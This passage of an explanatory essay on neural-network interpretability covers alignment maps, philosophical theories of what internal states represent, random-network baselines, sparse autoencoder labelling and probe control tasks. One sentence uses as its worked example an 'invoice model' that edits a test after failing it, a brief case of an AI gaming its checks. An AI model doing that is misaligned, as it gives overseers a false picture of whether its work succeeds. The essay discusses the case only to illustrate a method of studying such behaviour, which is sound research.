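The algorithm-first results for that network are more encouraging. The researchers tested 56 formulas for exclusive-or, and the swaps ruled out all but four. All four are built from the same two facts, whether at least one input is true and whether both are. Two of them even use the same neurons and differ only in which state counts as "true", so a neuron that stands for "both" in one stands for "not both" in the other. The four formulas look like one algorithm written in several notations. The difficulty remains for the first network, where two algorithms with different steps passed.

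It is also unclear how far results from tiny networks apply to large ones. When the researchers trained one network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell with each added task, up to four tasks, plausibly because the network had less spare capacity. The huge number of tasks a language model performs might leave fewer explanations, but its size might leave more. The largest network they tested distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few small layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why it would.

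### What an unrestricted mapping can do

When a value is spread across many neurons, researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible translation of a layer's activity into new coordinates. They swap one group of coordinates between two runs, translate back, and let the network continue. A linear map does little more than rotate the axes. A non-linear map can bend the space in complicated ways, and researchers can train it until the swaps give the outputs they want.

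*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, and a few further assumptions hold, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activity in every layer, so no information about the input is lost. Every layer must have some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output. The network must also have enough parts, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps. The match covers interventions that swap in values produced by actual inputs.

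Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activity in the network, so the map can match that activity to the value the algorithm would have at that step. After a swap, it can translate the new values into whatever activity makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only produces the output the map has already determined.

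The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. In each example, two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find something, and the sentence ends "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

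With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were random. A network with random weights cannot do the task, so the map must account for much of the score. This is strong evidence that passing a swap test proves little when researchers have trained a powerful map to pass it. One map did badly on names it had not been trained on, which suggests that it had learned about particular names and not about their order.

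Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's success at the task.

On another task, a small network had to compare the items within each of two pairs and report whether the two comparisons had the same result. Linear maps could recover the result of each comparison in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while non-linear maps recovered it almost perfectly in every layer. So even a modest claim about where a network holds information can depend on which maps the researcher allows.

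### What would narrow the choice?

The most direct remedy is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear ones when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. But networks compute non-linear functions, and other researchers have found features that do not seem to be stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view of their own language-model results but admit that they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may compute part of the result itself. Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test harder to pass, but it rests on an assumption about networks that needs its own evidence.

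The theorem threatens the Dallas explanation less directly, because Lindsey and colleagues fixed their features, labels and groups before looking at what the model did, rather than training a map until "Sacramento" came out. But they had already made assumptions by using a replacement model that describes all activity in terms of rarely active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, a related tool for splitting activity into features, has already assumed that the network's features are rarely active and stored linearly. Another tool might divide the same activity differently, and its features might pass similar tests.

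Testing on new cases helps with every method. A map that had seemed perfect failed on the unseen names. Researchers could likewise test the "Texas" features on sentences about Houston or El Paso, which were not used to choose them. Méloux and colleagues also recommend that researchers justify leaving the rest of the network out of an explanation and check the explanation against several criteria at once. They doubt that simplicity alone can decide between explanations, since it would be strange to reject a quite different one because it needs one more neuron.

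They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network might accept any explanation that lets them do so. That is reasonable, but which explanations are good enough depends on what the person plans to do. Someone can predict that the model will answer "Austin" without knowing whether it first works out that Dallas is in Texas. But if a developer edits the model so that it places Dallas in Oklahoma, the two-step route leads to "Oklahoma City" while the memorised shortcut still leads to "Austin". To predict the edited model's answer, the developer needs to know how strong each route is.

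Pluralism also works best for explanations that answer different questions or use different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues held both constant, so pluralism can't reconcile all their rival explanations in this way. Some are the same algorithm in different notation. Others may describe separate parts of the network that carry the same signal, and these can all be true. Where two explanations conflict, as the readings of the neuron with impossible inputs do, a further intervention can often decide between them. In such cases there is a fact about which explanation is right, even though the tests researchers happened to run left it underdetermined.

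Sutter and colleagues' theorem comes closer to indeterminacy, but researchers have a reason to prefer some reversible maps to others. A map that has to be retrained whenever a new name appears contains much of the algorithm itself, while one that works on new names without retraining leaves more of the computation to the network. If all reversible maps were equally good, there would be no fact about which algorithm a network follows, even for someone who knew all its weights. This difference between maps narrows the choice, although it may not always leave exactly one.

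## Do a network's internal states represent anything?

When researchers swapped the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". So these features affect which capital the model names. This doesn't show that any of them is *about* Texas, since a key affects a lock without being about it. Williams and colleagues point out that something must make a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have several theories of what that is, mostly developed for people and animals.

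The theories are easiest to compare on a case where they disagree. Suppose a model trained on captioned photographs has a feature that responds to dogs. Researchers run the model on 100,000 photographs, of which 5,000 show a dog and 100 show a wolf. The feature fires on 4,500 of the dog photographs, 90 of the wolf photographs and 410 others, mainly of foxes and soft toys. Its response to the 90 wolves is an error if the feature means *dog*, but correct if it means *doglike animal*.

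### Information

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that Fred Dretske and other philosophers held that a state can represent something only if it carries information about that thing. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that a dog is present only if it guarantees that one is, given certain background conditions. The dog feature fails this test because something else causes a tenth of its firings. At most, it carries the information that there is a dog, a wolf, a fox, a soft toy or one of the other things that set it off.

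A looser definition requires only that the state make a dog more likely. When the feature fires, the probability of a dog rises eighteenfold, from 5% to 90%, but the probability of a wolf also rises eighteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.8%. The feature probably carries information about leads and tennis balls too. Correlation is too weak to give a state its content because almost any state correlates with many things. A successful probe has the same limitation. Goldstein and Levinstein credit the philosopher Jacqueline Harding with connecting information theories to probing.

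Correlation also cannot explain how a representation could be wrong. Someone who mistakes a wolf for a dog has a false belief, and we can call it false only because its content, a dog, differs from its cause, a wolf. If the dog feature represented whatever activated it, it could never be wrong, and saying that it represents something would add nothing to saying that it activates.

Dretske tried to explain how a state can misrepresent by tying its content to the information it carries at the end of a learning period. If the training photographs included no wolves or other lookalikes, the feature may have carried the information that a dog was present, and it could later misrepresent a wolf as a dog. But the content then depends on luck, because the feature would have fired at a wolf if one had appeared during training.

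### Causes

A photograph of one identical twin is of her and not her sister, although it resembles both equally. According to causal theories, it is of her because she caused it. The simplest causal theories have the same trouble with error, because a wolf did cause the feature to fire, so they can't count that as a mistake.

Jerry Fodor's solution uses the example of a mule painted with stripes. The mule can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped causing that thought, the mule would stop too, but zebras would still cause it if nobody ever painted a mule. So the thought is about zebras, and it is mistaken when the mule causes it.

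Researchers could try something similar on the dog feature by retraining the model. Suppose they can remove the feature's response to wolves without affecting its response to dogs, but can't remove its response to dogs without losing its response to wolves. Then the response to wolves depends on the response to dogs, and on Fodor's theory the feature means *dog*. If the two responses always disappear together, the theory gives no reason to prefer *dog* to *doglike animal*.

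Other causal theories explain a state's content by how the state came to have its role. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply externalism of this kind to AI. In their example, a system called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank turns down her mortgage application. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't learn this from a diagram of the network, but its training history helps. The programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program could have ended up evaluating people's political affiliation.

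Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about risk because of this history. They add that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on humans, so philosophers need more abstract versions for AI. For the dog feature, the relevant history would include the people who wrote the captions, who called dogs "dogs" and wolves "wolves". If the feature gets its content from their word "dog", it misrepresents every wolf it fires at, however often that happens.

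The book includes a dialogue with Alfred, an imaginary "dismissive sceptic" who wants philosophers to go away. Even if the bank needs only a score that works, whether it works depends on what it is about. Suppose the human assessors were unfairly hard on people from one neighbourhood, and SmartCredit learned to copy them. Lucie's score of 550 may then be false if it means that she is a high risk, but it is true if it means that an assessor would have given her 550. This answers the sceptic but raises a problem for externalism, because the training history connects the score to both risk and the assessors' opinions, and something more has to decide which of them the score is about.

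A model trained only on text has a less direct connection to dogs than one trained on photographs. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that this prevents it from representing them, since its states may be connected to dogs through the training text. Mandelkern and Linzen made a similar argument about its words. A state can also represent something that didn't cause it. For example, a barometer reading can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

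### Structure

Structural theories hold that mental states represent things through relations among the states that match relations among the things, much as distances between symbols on a map correspond to distances between places. On this view, a model's dog feature represents something only through its place in a pattern of features. It might be nearer to the wolf feature than to the cat feature, and nearer to the cat feature than to one for bridges.

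How we should describe the dog feature's response to a wolf therefore depends on the model's other features. If the model also has a wolf feature, and that one fires more strongly, the dog feature may only be responding to the wolf's resemblance to dogs. If the model has no wolf feature, the dog feature may represent doglike animals in general, in which case its response to the wolf is correct.

The response could also be interference. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that networks seem to store more features in a layer than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. If the dog and wolf directions are 80 degrees apart instead of 90, an activity of 10 along the wolf direction also produces about 1.7 along the dog direction. A weak dog response to a wolf would then be a side effect of how the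 network stores features, so it would be odd to call it a mistake about the animal.

There is some evidence of matching structure in language models. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that in models trained only on text, the relations among internal patterns for colour words partly mirror how similar the colours look to people. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. After examples with only northerly and easterly directions, it could also name southerly and westerly ones, which suggests that the model captured something of how the directions are related.

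But GPT-3 could also learn to label rotated grids from a few examples. The same pattern of relations fitted both the ordinary and the rotated directions, so the pattern alone can't determine which way is north. Goldstein and Levinstein accept the general point, and think structural conditions must be combined with another theory to determine what a state refers to.

### Function

Teleosemantic theories explain how a state can be wrong the same way we explain how a toaster can be defective, by appealing to its function. A state represents dogs if its function is to indicate dogs, and it misrepresents when something else causes it to fire. In animals, a state's function is whatever explains why natural selection preserved it.

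If training is enough like natural selection, as the comparison with the eagle's wing suggested, a network's states can have functions too. Goldstein and Levinstein accept the comparison. They don't think it matters that genetic mutations are random while training changes weights in a direction that reduces error, because both processes create a standard for what counts as working normally. Beckmann and Queloz report a similar argument by Mollo and Millière, who treat training as a form of selection through learning. This seems right for features that improve predictions, but a feature that training left behind by accident would have no function, and so no content on this theory.

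It is harder to say *which* function a feature has. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and Karen Neander thinks the states represent such objects. But the states helped toads because many of those objects were flies, so one could also argue that they represent flies. Similarly, training preserved the dog feature because it helped to predict captions. It may have done so by indicating dogs, by indicating furry four-legged shapes, or by indicating that the word "dog" was likely to come up. If the feature fires at a wolf, that is an error in the first case and correct in the second. In the third, it depends on whether the caption writer called the animal a dog.

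Sceptics about language models prefer the last option. They argue that training rewards a model only for predicting words, so its states can't be about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means of predicting words. They add that the sceptics' argument would also cast doubt on whether human thoughts are about the world, since evolution rewards only survival and reproduction, yet people think about dogs. This is a good reply, but it shows only that training could produce states about dogs.

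### What the experiments add

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions these theories set for representation. Their central case is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. Probes could then use the model's activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

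The probes alone could have been misleading, because a probe that had learned the rules could have worked out the position from activity that merely recorded the moves. The researchers therefore edited the activity to correspond to a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. These results are hard to explain unless the model keeps track of the board.

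Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss evidence against internal representation. Other researchers suggest that the Othello model uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general ones, to choose its moves from the board position. Some language models that can use "A is B" fail when the statement is reversed to "B is A". They conclude that representation may be a matter of degree. Even a robot vacuum cleaner might partly meet some of the conditions for it, though they think language models meet them much better.

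A weakness of this survey is that the evidence for different conditions often comes from different models. The board experiment supports the conditions on information and causal effect, while the colour study supports the one on structure. These results leave open whether a single state meets all of them. Even a state that did could lack one agreed content. For example, the dog feature might mean *dog* according to its causal history and *furry shape* according to its function.

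Beckmann and Queloz examine a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It fires at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and at pictures of the bridge, and it reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present. Beckmann and Queloz agree that this correlation isn't enough to show that the feature represents the bridge, because any system that compresses its data efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. They add two criteria from recent philosophical work. The feature has to play a causal role in the model's behaviour concerning the bridge, and the model has to use the feature in a way that explains the model's success.

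As evidence for the causal role, they cite a steering experiment in which researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and Claude said that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output. It is weaker evidence on the other criterion, because the feature explains a failure here rather than a success. A more relevant test would remove the feature and check whether the model can still name the orange bridge in San Francisco.

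Removing information about a property from a model's internal states doesn't necessarily show whether the model used it. One method, iterated nullspace projection, repeatedly deletes the directions from which a linear probe can read the property. If performance doesn't change, the model may still have used the information, which might survive in a form that linear probes can't read. Worse performance is also inconclusive, since the deleted directions may also have carried information about other properties.

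### Does the content have to be somewhere?

Lucie points to one neuron in the middle of SmartCredit and asks what its output, 13,483, indicates about her. The bank replies that only the network as a whole means anything, not any particular point in it. She wonders how meaningless steps could add up to a meaningful score. This is possible, since the word "dog" has a meaning even though none of its letters is about part of a dog.

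*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* gives a more careful argument for doubting that a network's parts have contents. It considers the idea that every weight is involved in representing everything. If so, adding one training example, or just repeating the training, would change what every unit responds to. The contents of individual units would then be accidental, so there would be no good reason to expect units to have specific contents.

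*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* raises a similar doubt about layers. Researchers studying a network that predicts material properties reported that its early layers grouped the chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers represented interactions between elements. The paper objects that each layer only transforms the previous one. Similarly, a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, even if it preserves much information about the orchard.

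The argument from retraining is convincing for single neurons but weaker for directions. Two people's brains differ in detail, yet both people can think about dogs. Likewise, two training runs might produce dog features made up of different neurons. The paper also grants that patterns of activity represent things in the *functional* sense common in neuroscience, where a representation is a mechanism that helps achieve some goal. It questions whether the parts of a network correspond to aspects of the world in enough detail for scientists to learn from them how the world works. One can share this doubt and still think that the Othello model represents its board.

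Even if some contents have a definite location, others may not. Dennett distinguished explicit representation, in which some state stands for a thing, from tacit representation, which consists only in how the system is disposed to behave. A chess program might rate a move highly because a search through thousands of positions favoured it. The program will store the rating, but it needn't have any state that stands for the reason. Similarly, a language model might consistently write about dogs as animals that need walks without having a feature for that fact.

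This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find out everything a model represents by cataloguing its features. A complete catalogue could still leave out what the model represents tacitly. It could also contain features that aren't about anything outside the model, such as one that counts the steps in a calculation. Researchers who looked only at the texts that activate such a feature might never work out what it does.

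### Concepts and their stand-ins

A state can represent dogs without being a *concept* of a dog. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, uses a standard for concepts that is fairly modest, enough so that some animals can meet it. One requirement is that the animal can combine concepts in different ways. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine a representation of that individual with different representations of its role. The animal must also be able to use a concept when the thing it represents is absent, as when it finds a new route to a distant place.

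Boge thinks networks have "functional concept proxies" instead of concepts. These are parts of a network that give it abilities like those concepts give people, but that sometimes fail in ways that show they are substitutes. He gives two main kinds of reason for this caution. First, there is little evidence that present networks are conscious, and consciousness may matter for how concepts work. Second, networks make mistakes that someone with the concept would be unlikely to make.

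The argument from mistakes is better because it doesn't depend on a disputed connection between concepts and consciousness, but it needs a way to tell which mistakes show that a feature is only a proxy. People also mistake wolves for dogs, so a dog feature firing at a wolf isn't evidence that it is a proxy. Firing at an empty lawn with a dog lead on it would be better evidence.

The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' body language. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on cues that won't work elsewhere. Boge is more interested in the opposite case, which he calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". A network might succeed because it responds to a real and general pattern in the data that no human has a concept for. Its predictions would be good, but scientists wouldn't understand what they depend on.

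### Does a whole model represent its target?

A portrait represents a person but has no representations of its own. Boge draws the same distinction for networks, which could *be* scientific representations, *have* representations, or both. So finding a dog feature in a network doesn't settle whether the network as a whole is a scientific model of anything.

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* argues that trained networks do represent their targets. Scientists interpret the numbers that go in and come out as quantities such as height and weight, and the paper thinks this is enough for the network to be a representation of some kind. But it differs from a simple linear model such as

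$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$$

in which nearly every term stands for something. Since nobody can assign such meanings to most of a network's parts, the paper classes networks with highly idealised models. An example is a model of flowing liquid in which time and space come in discrete steps. It reproduces the large-scale flow, but it would be a mistake to draw conclusions about real liquids from its grid.

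The philosopher Emily Sullivan holds a similar view, comparing networks to the idealised toy models that scientists often learn from. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that scientists decide what a toy model's parts stand for and reason about those parts to reach conclusions about the world, whereas with a typical network they run the calculation and accept the result. Kieval concludes that, under theories of representation that require such a mapping between parts and target, networks don't represent their targets.

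Other theories count a model as a representation if scientists can justify the conclusions they draw from it, and don't require any particular relation between the model and its target. Kieval thinks these theories suit networks better, but if any accurate calculation counted as justification, every good predictor would be a scientific representation and the term would mean very little. His solution is to look at the network's design. If scientists use what they know about the target to choose the architecture, they have some reason to think that training has picked up real structure in the target, which they don't have with an off-the-shelf network.

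AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may be an example of the better kind. As Boge describes, its design draws on the evolutionary history of proteins, known physical forces and geometry. This gives scientists a reason to interpret the parts they designed, but it doesn't show what the learned weights stand for. If a generic network kept making correct predictions about new kinds of protein, that would also be some evidence that it had picked up real structure. Kieval's argument is therefore more convincing as an account of what justifies an interpretation before such tests than as a requirement for representing anything at all.

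Kieval also doubts that probes and interventions can turn a generic network into a scientific representation, because they mainly explain the network rather than its target. This doubt doesn't affect the dog feature, which could represent dogs even if a zoologist couldn't learn anything about dogs from the network.

### Three ways to deny that there is content

"The network doesn't represent anything" can mean that its states have no content. The Othello experiments are strong evidence against this, at least on theories that explain representation in terms of information, causes, structure or function. Some philosophers think representation depends on conscious experience, or can't be explained by anything more basic. They could accept every Othello result and still deny that the model represents the board.

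It can also mean that the network has **no local content**, so that it represents things only as a whole or through its dispositions to behave. This can be true of one ability and false of another in the same network. Researchers were able to locate the Othello board square by square, but they may not find the model's reason for choosing a move, because no single state stands for it.

Finally, it can mean that the network has **no content in human terms**. The dog feature might respond to dogs, wolves and some soft toys but not to hairless dogs, a class that no language has a word for. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* asks what reason we could have to believe in contents that people couldn't interpret even in principle. Boge's problem suggests an answer, at least for contents that nobody can interpret *yet*. If the feature helps the model predict correctly on new photographs,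 and the model loses that success when the feature is removed, we have reason to think the feature tracks something. Researchers who labelled it "dog" would then be mistaken about what it represents.

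## How can researchers tell content they found from content they read in?

Researchers could also mislabel a feature "dog" because they are good at seeing themes, even if its activity means nothing. Given twenty passages picked at random, a determined reader could probably argue that they are all about change, or all about relationships. So an interpretation that fits the passages researchers have looked at is weak evidence that there was anything to interpret. They also need to know how often the same method produces a convincing interpretation when there is nothing to find.

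### A dead fish in a brain scanner

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, but this result was a statistical error. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If noise passes the test one time in a thousand, about ten cubes out of 10,000 will pass even when there is no brain activity. The remedy is to make the test stricter as the number of cubes grows.

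Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Several broad patterns in its activity still correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

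Researchers have found that most of the main interpretation methods can give misleading results. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that mattered most to the output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that the highlights can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Probes can recover linguistic information from random networks with surprisingly high accuracy. Interventions don't solve the problem by themselves, since Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm to a random network by using flexible maps. Researchers may also remove a part that seemed causally important and find that the behaviour doesn't change, because other parts can do the same job.

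The comparison with the salmon is imperfect, though, because a random network's activity depends on its input, while nothing in the dead fish depended on the photographs. A review that contains the word "awful" produces different activity from one that doesn't, whatever the weights are. The probe on the random BERT may therefore have found real information about the reviews that didn't come from training. A stricter threshold would remove false positives due to noise, but not findings of this kind.

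### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose to treat an explanation as a quantity that researchers estimate from data, like the average height of a population. First, the researchers fix three things: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of how wrong an answer is. For the invoice model, the questions might be how often it would edit the test after one failure, after five, or with a certain feature suppressed. The researchers might allow any rule that mentions at most three features, and measure the gap between the predicted and actual rates of editing. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error:

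$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ gives to } q)\big]$$

Here $e$ is a candidate explanation, $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen set, and $D$ is the measure of error.

Researchers can run the model only a limited number of times, so they should report their uncertainty along with their preferred explanation, just as clinical researchers report a margin of error with a trial's results. If two incompatible explanations answer every chosen question equally well, more runs won't distinguish between them, and researchers should report both.

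This framework allows people to want different explanations, but which one does best at a given job is still a factual question. The framework gives content no special status, so a label such as "obligation" is useful only if it helps answer the chosen questions, for instance by predicting which new passages will activate the feature.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest a simple test against a null hypothesis, the assumption that random computation would produce an equally good result. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ networks with the same design but random weights, and calculate

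$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

A small value means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, Méloux and colleagues found that every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing on the film reviews, but none did significantly better than the random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The third test used a probe on a small Pythia language model to predict where places are on the map. The numbers that encode the place names were already somewhat informative before the network processed them, but by the last layers the trained network did significantly better than versions with random layers.

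The film-review result doesn't show that training taught BERT nothing about favourable and unfavourable reviews. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass at the usual 5% threshold. Testing all 12 of BERT's layers, with the simplest correction for multiple tests, would require at least 239 random networks before any layer could pass. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, which suggests that a larger experiment might find a difference.

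### How a computer labels a feature

The best-known random-network result concerns sparse autoencoders. A layer's activity at one token is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here $x$ is the activity, each $d_j$ is a direction, and $z_j$ is its strength. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero, which is what "sparse" means. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes their strengths, until the sum comes close to $x$. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) approximated lists of 2,304 numbers using a stock of 73,728 directions, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Researchers call each entry in the stock a *latent* and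 hope it corresponds to a feature the original network uses.

Nobody can label so many latents by hand, so researchers show a language model the passages that activate a latent most strongly and ask it for a short description. To score the description, they give it to a language model together with passages in which some words are marked. The marked words activated the latent in some passages but not in others, and the language model has to judge which passages are marked correctly. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

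### High scores from random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared such scores on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each, they trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the network:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a **fully re-randomised** model, in which random numbers with the same average and spread replaced the trained weights;
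- a **partly re-randomised** model, which kept the trained embeddings (the numbers with which each token enters the network) but had random weights in between;
- the model as it was **before training**;
- a **control**, which kept the trained weights but gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so that "dog" never entered the network the same way twice.

They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. They also print individual scores for 16 randomly sampled latents from each version of this model. These average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both re-randomised models and 0.49 for the control. The autoencoders also reproduced the activity of the trained and random versions with broadly similar accuracy.

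Many of the latents in the random models responded to a single token. One fired on the word "vegetables" and scored 0.96, and another fired on the "&" sign and scored 1.00. The labels for these latents are correct, but they describe only the input text.

Other labels seem to describe meaning that the interpreter supplied. One latent in the fully re-randomised model had the description "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.946. None of the five passages printed with it expresses gratitude, but all contain the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and "découvrir". The latent may respond to thanks in other passages, but a reader who saw only the description and the score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

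The scores can also be too low. In the trained model, one latent's five printed passages all concern the company Procter & Gamble, but its description was "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and it scored only 0.71. A person would probably have found a better label at once.

The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores clearly separated the two when the networks had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate descriptions. One of these, in a late layer of the largest model, responded to parts of surnames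 such as Jolie and Dunham.

Results may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of models trained on chess games, where sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a useful idea in chess, such as a fork, needn't be rare the way a particular word is rare in text.

### Why structure survives random weights

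Any passage contains only a few of the many thousands of possible tokens, and each token normally enters the network as the same list of numbers. Random weights scramble this list, but they scramble it the same way every time. In the simplest case, a layer just multiplies its input by a grid of random weights, $W$. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, so is the output:

$$Wx = z_1 (W d_1) + z_2 (W d_2) + \dots + z_m (W d_m)$$

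An autoencoder can still find a direction for "vegetables" because the directions have changed but kept their strengths. The control removes this regularity by giving "vegetables" different numbers each time, which explains why its scores fell to chance.

Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so this argument doesn't apply to them exactly. In simulations with small networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that the structure survives those steps, and that random networks may make their activity sparser than the input. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

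The study is a strong reason not to treat a high average score as evidence of learned content. It isn't evidence that trained networks lack such content, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it is. A blood test that comes back positive for everyone can't identify who is ill, but that doesn't mean everyone is healthy. The random network's "vegetables" latent does carry information about a word, but the network hasn't been trained to use that information and can't predict text. It would therefore fail any standard for representation, such as Harding's, that requires a system to use the information it carries.

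Researchers can also randomize parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an ordinary trained model but kept some components fixed at random values. In one version, the directions never changed. In another, random weights fixed which texts would activate each latent most, and training could adjust only the threshold and the directions. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones on automatic labels (0.87 against 0.90) and on whether single latents could predict familiar concepts (0.69 against 0.72). A third version left some room for learning by letting each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so not every result came from purely random directions.

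They also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions so they could check whether autoencoders recovered them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the known directions, although sums of the directions they learned accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth type recovered 43%. An autoencoder can thus describe activity fairly well using directions that had no part in producing it.

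### What a probe learns by itself

A probe is also a trained model, so it may have learned some of what researchers credit to the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this. Suppose a probe has to classify words as nouns or verbs. For the control task, researchers label each word in the vocabulary A or B by a single coin toss, so "river" might always be an A and "sing" always a B. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to encode these labels. If the probe still predicts them correctly, it has used the network's activity to recognise each word and has memorised the word's label.

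Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores the probe's *selectivity*. A probe that scores 95% on nouns and verbs and 94% on the coin tosses gives little evidence that the network itself distinguishes nouns from verbs. Scores of 90% and 60% would be better evidence, even though the first number is lower. But even the larger difference wouldn't show that the network *learned* the distinction, since a network with random weights might preserve enough information about the words for the same probe to succeed.

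In an invented example, a probe predicts from a network's activity whether a film review is favourable. Seventy per cent of the reviews are, so always answering "favourable" would be right 70% of the time. The probe is right 92% of the time on the trained network and 85% on a random network of the same design, presumably because words such as "dull" leave a trace in the activity of either network. On the trained network, the probe gains 22 percentage points over guessing, but it gains 15 on the random network too, so only 7 depend on training. Without the random network for comparison, the effect of training would look about three times as large as it is.

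A seven-point gain over the random network may still matter, because it cuts the probe's errors nearly in half, from 15% to 8%. But if the researchers tested only 100 reviews, the difference could easily be luck. Comparing against one random network isn't enough either. If twenty random networks scored between 78% and 93%, the trained network's 92% would be unremarkable.

The subtraction also doesn't show how the trained network gets its results. The 15 points measure what a probe can achieve on an untrained network, but training may have removed the traces of single words and replaced them with another way of recognising the same reviews as unfavourable.

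### What stronger evidence requires

If the researchers find a direction in the trained network and label it "unfavourable verdict", four kinds of check would make the label more credible, each by ruling out a different mistake.

- **Random baselines.** The researchers repeat the whole procedure on random networks, and give any probe a control task. If the trained network does clearly better, the result isn't just a product of the method or of words that survive random weights. The network might still carry the information without using it.
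- **Prediction on new material.** They fix the label and then predict what the direction will do on texts of another kind, such as restaurant reviews, or on sentences like "I expected it to be dull, but I was wrong." Success makes it unlikely that they fitted the label to the original passages with hindsight. It can't separate labels that lead to the same predictions.
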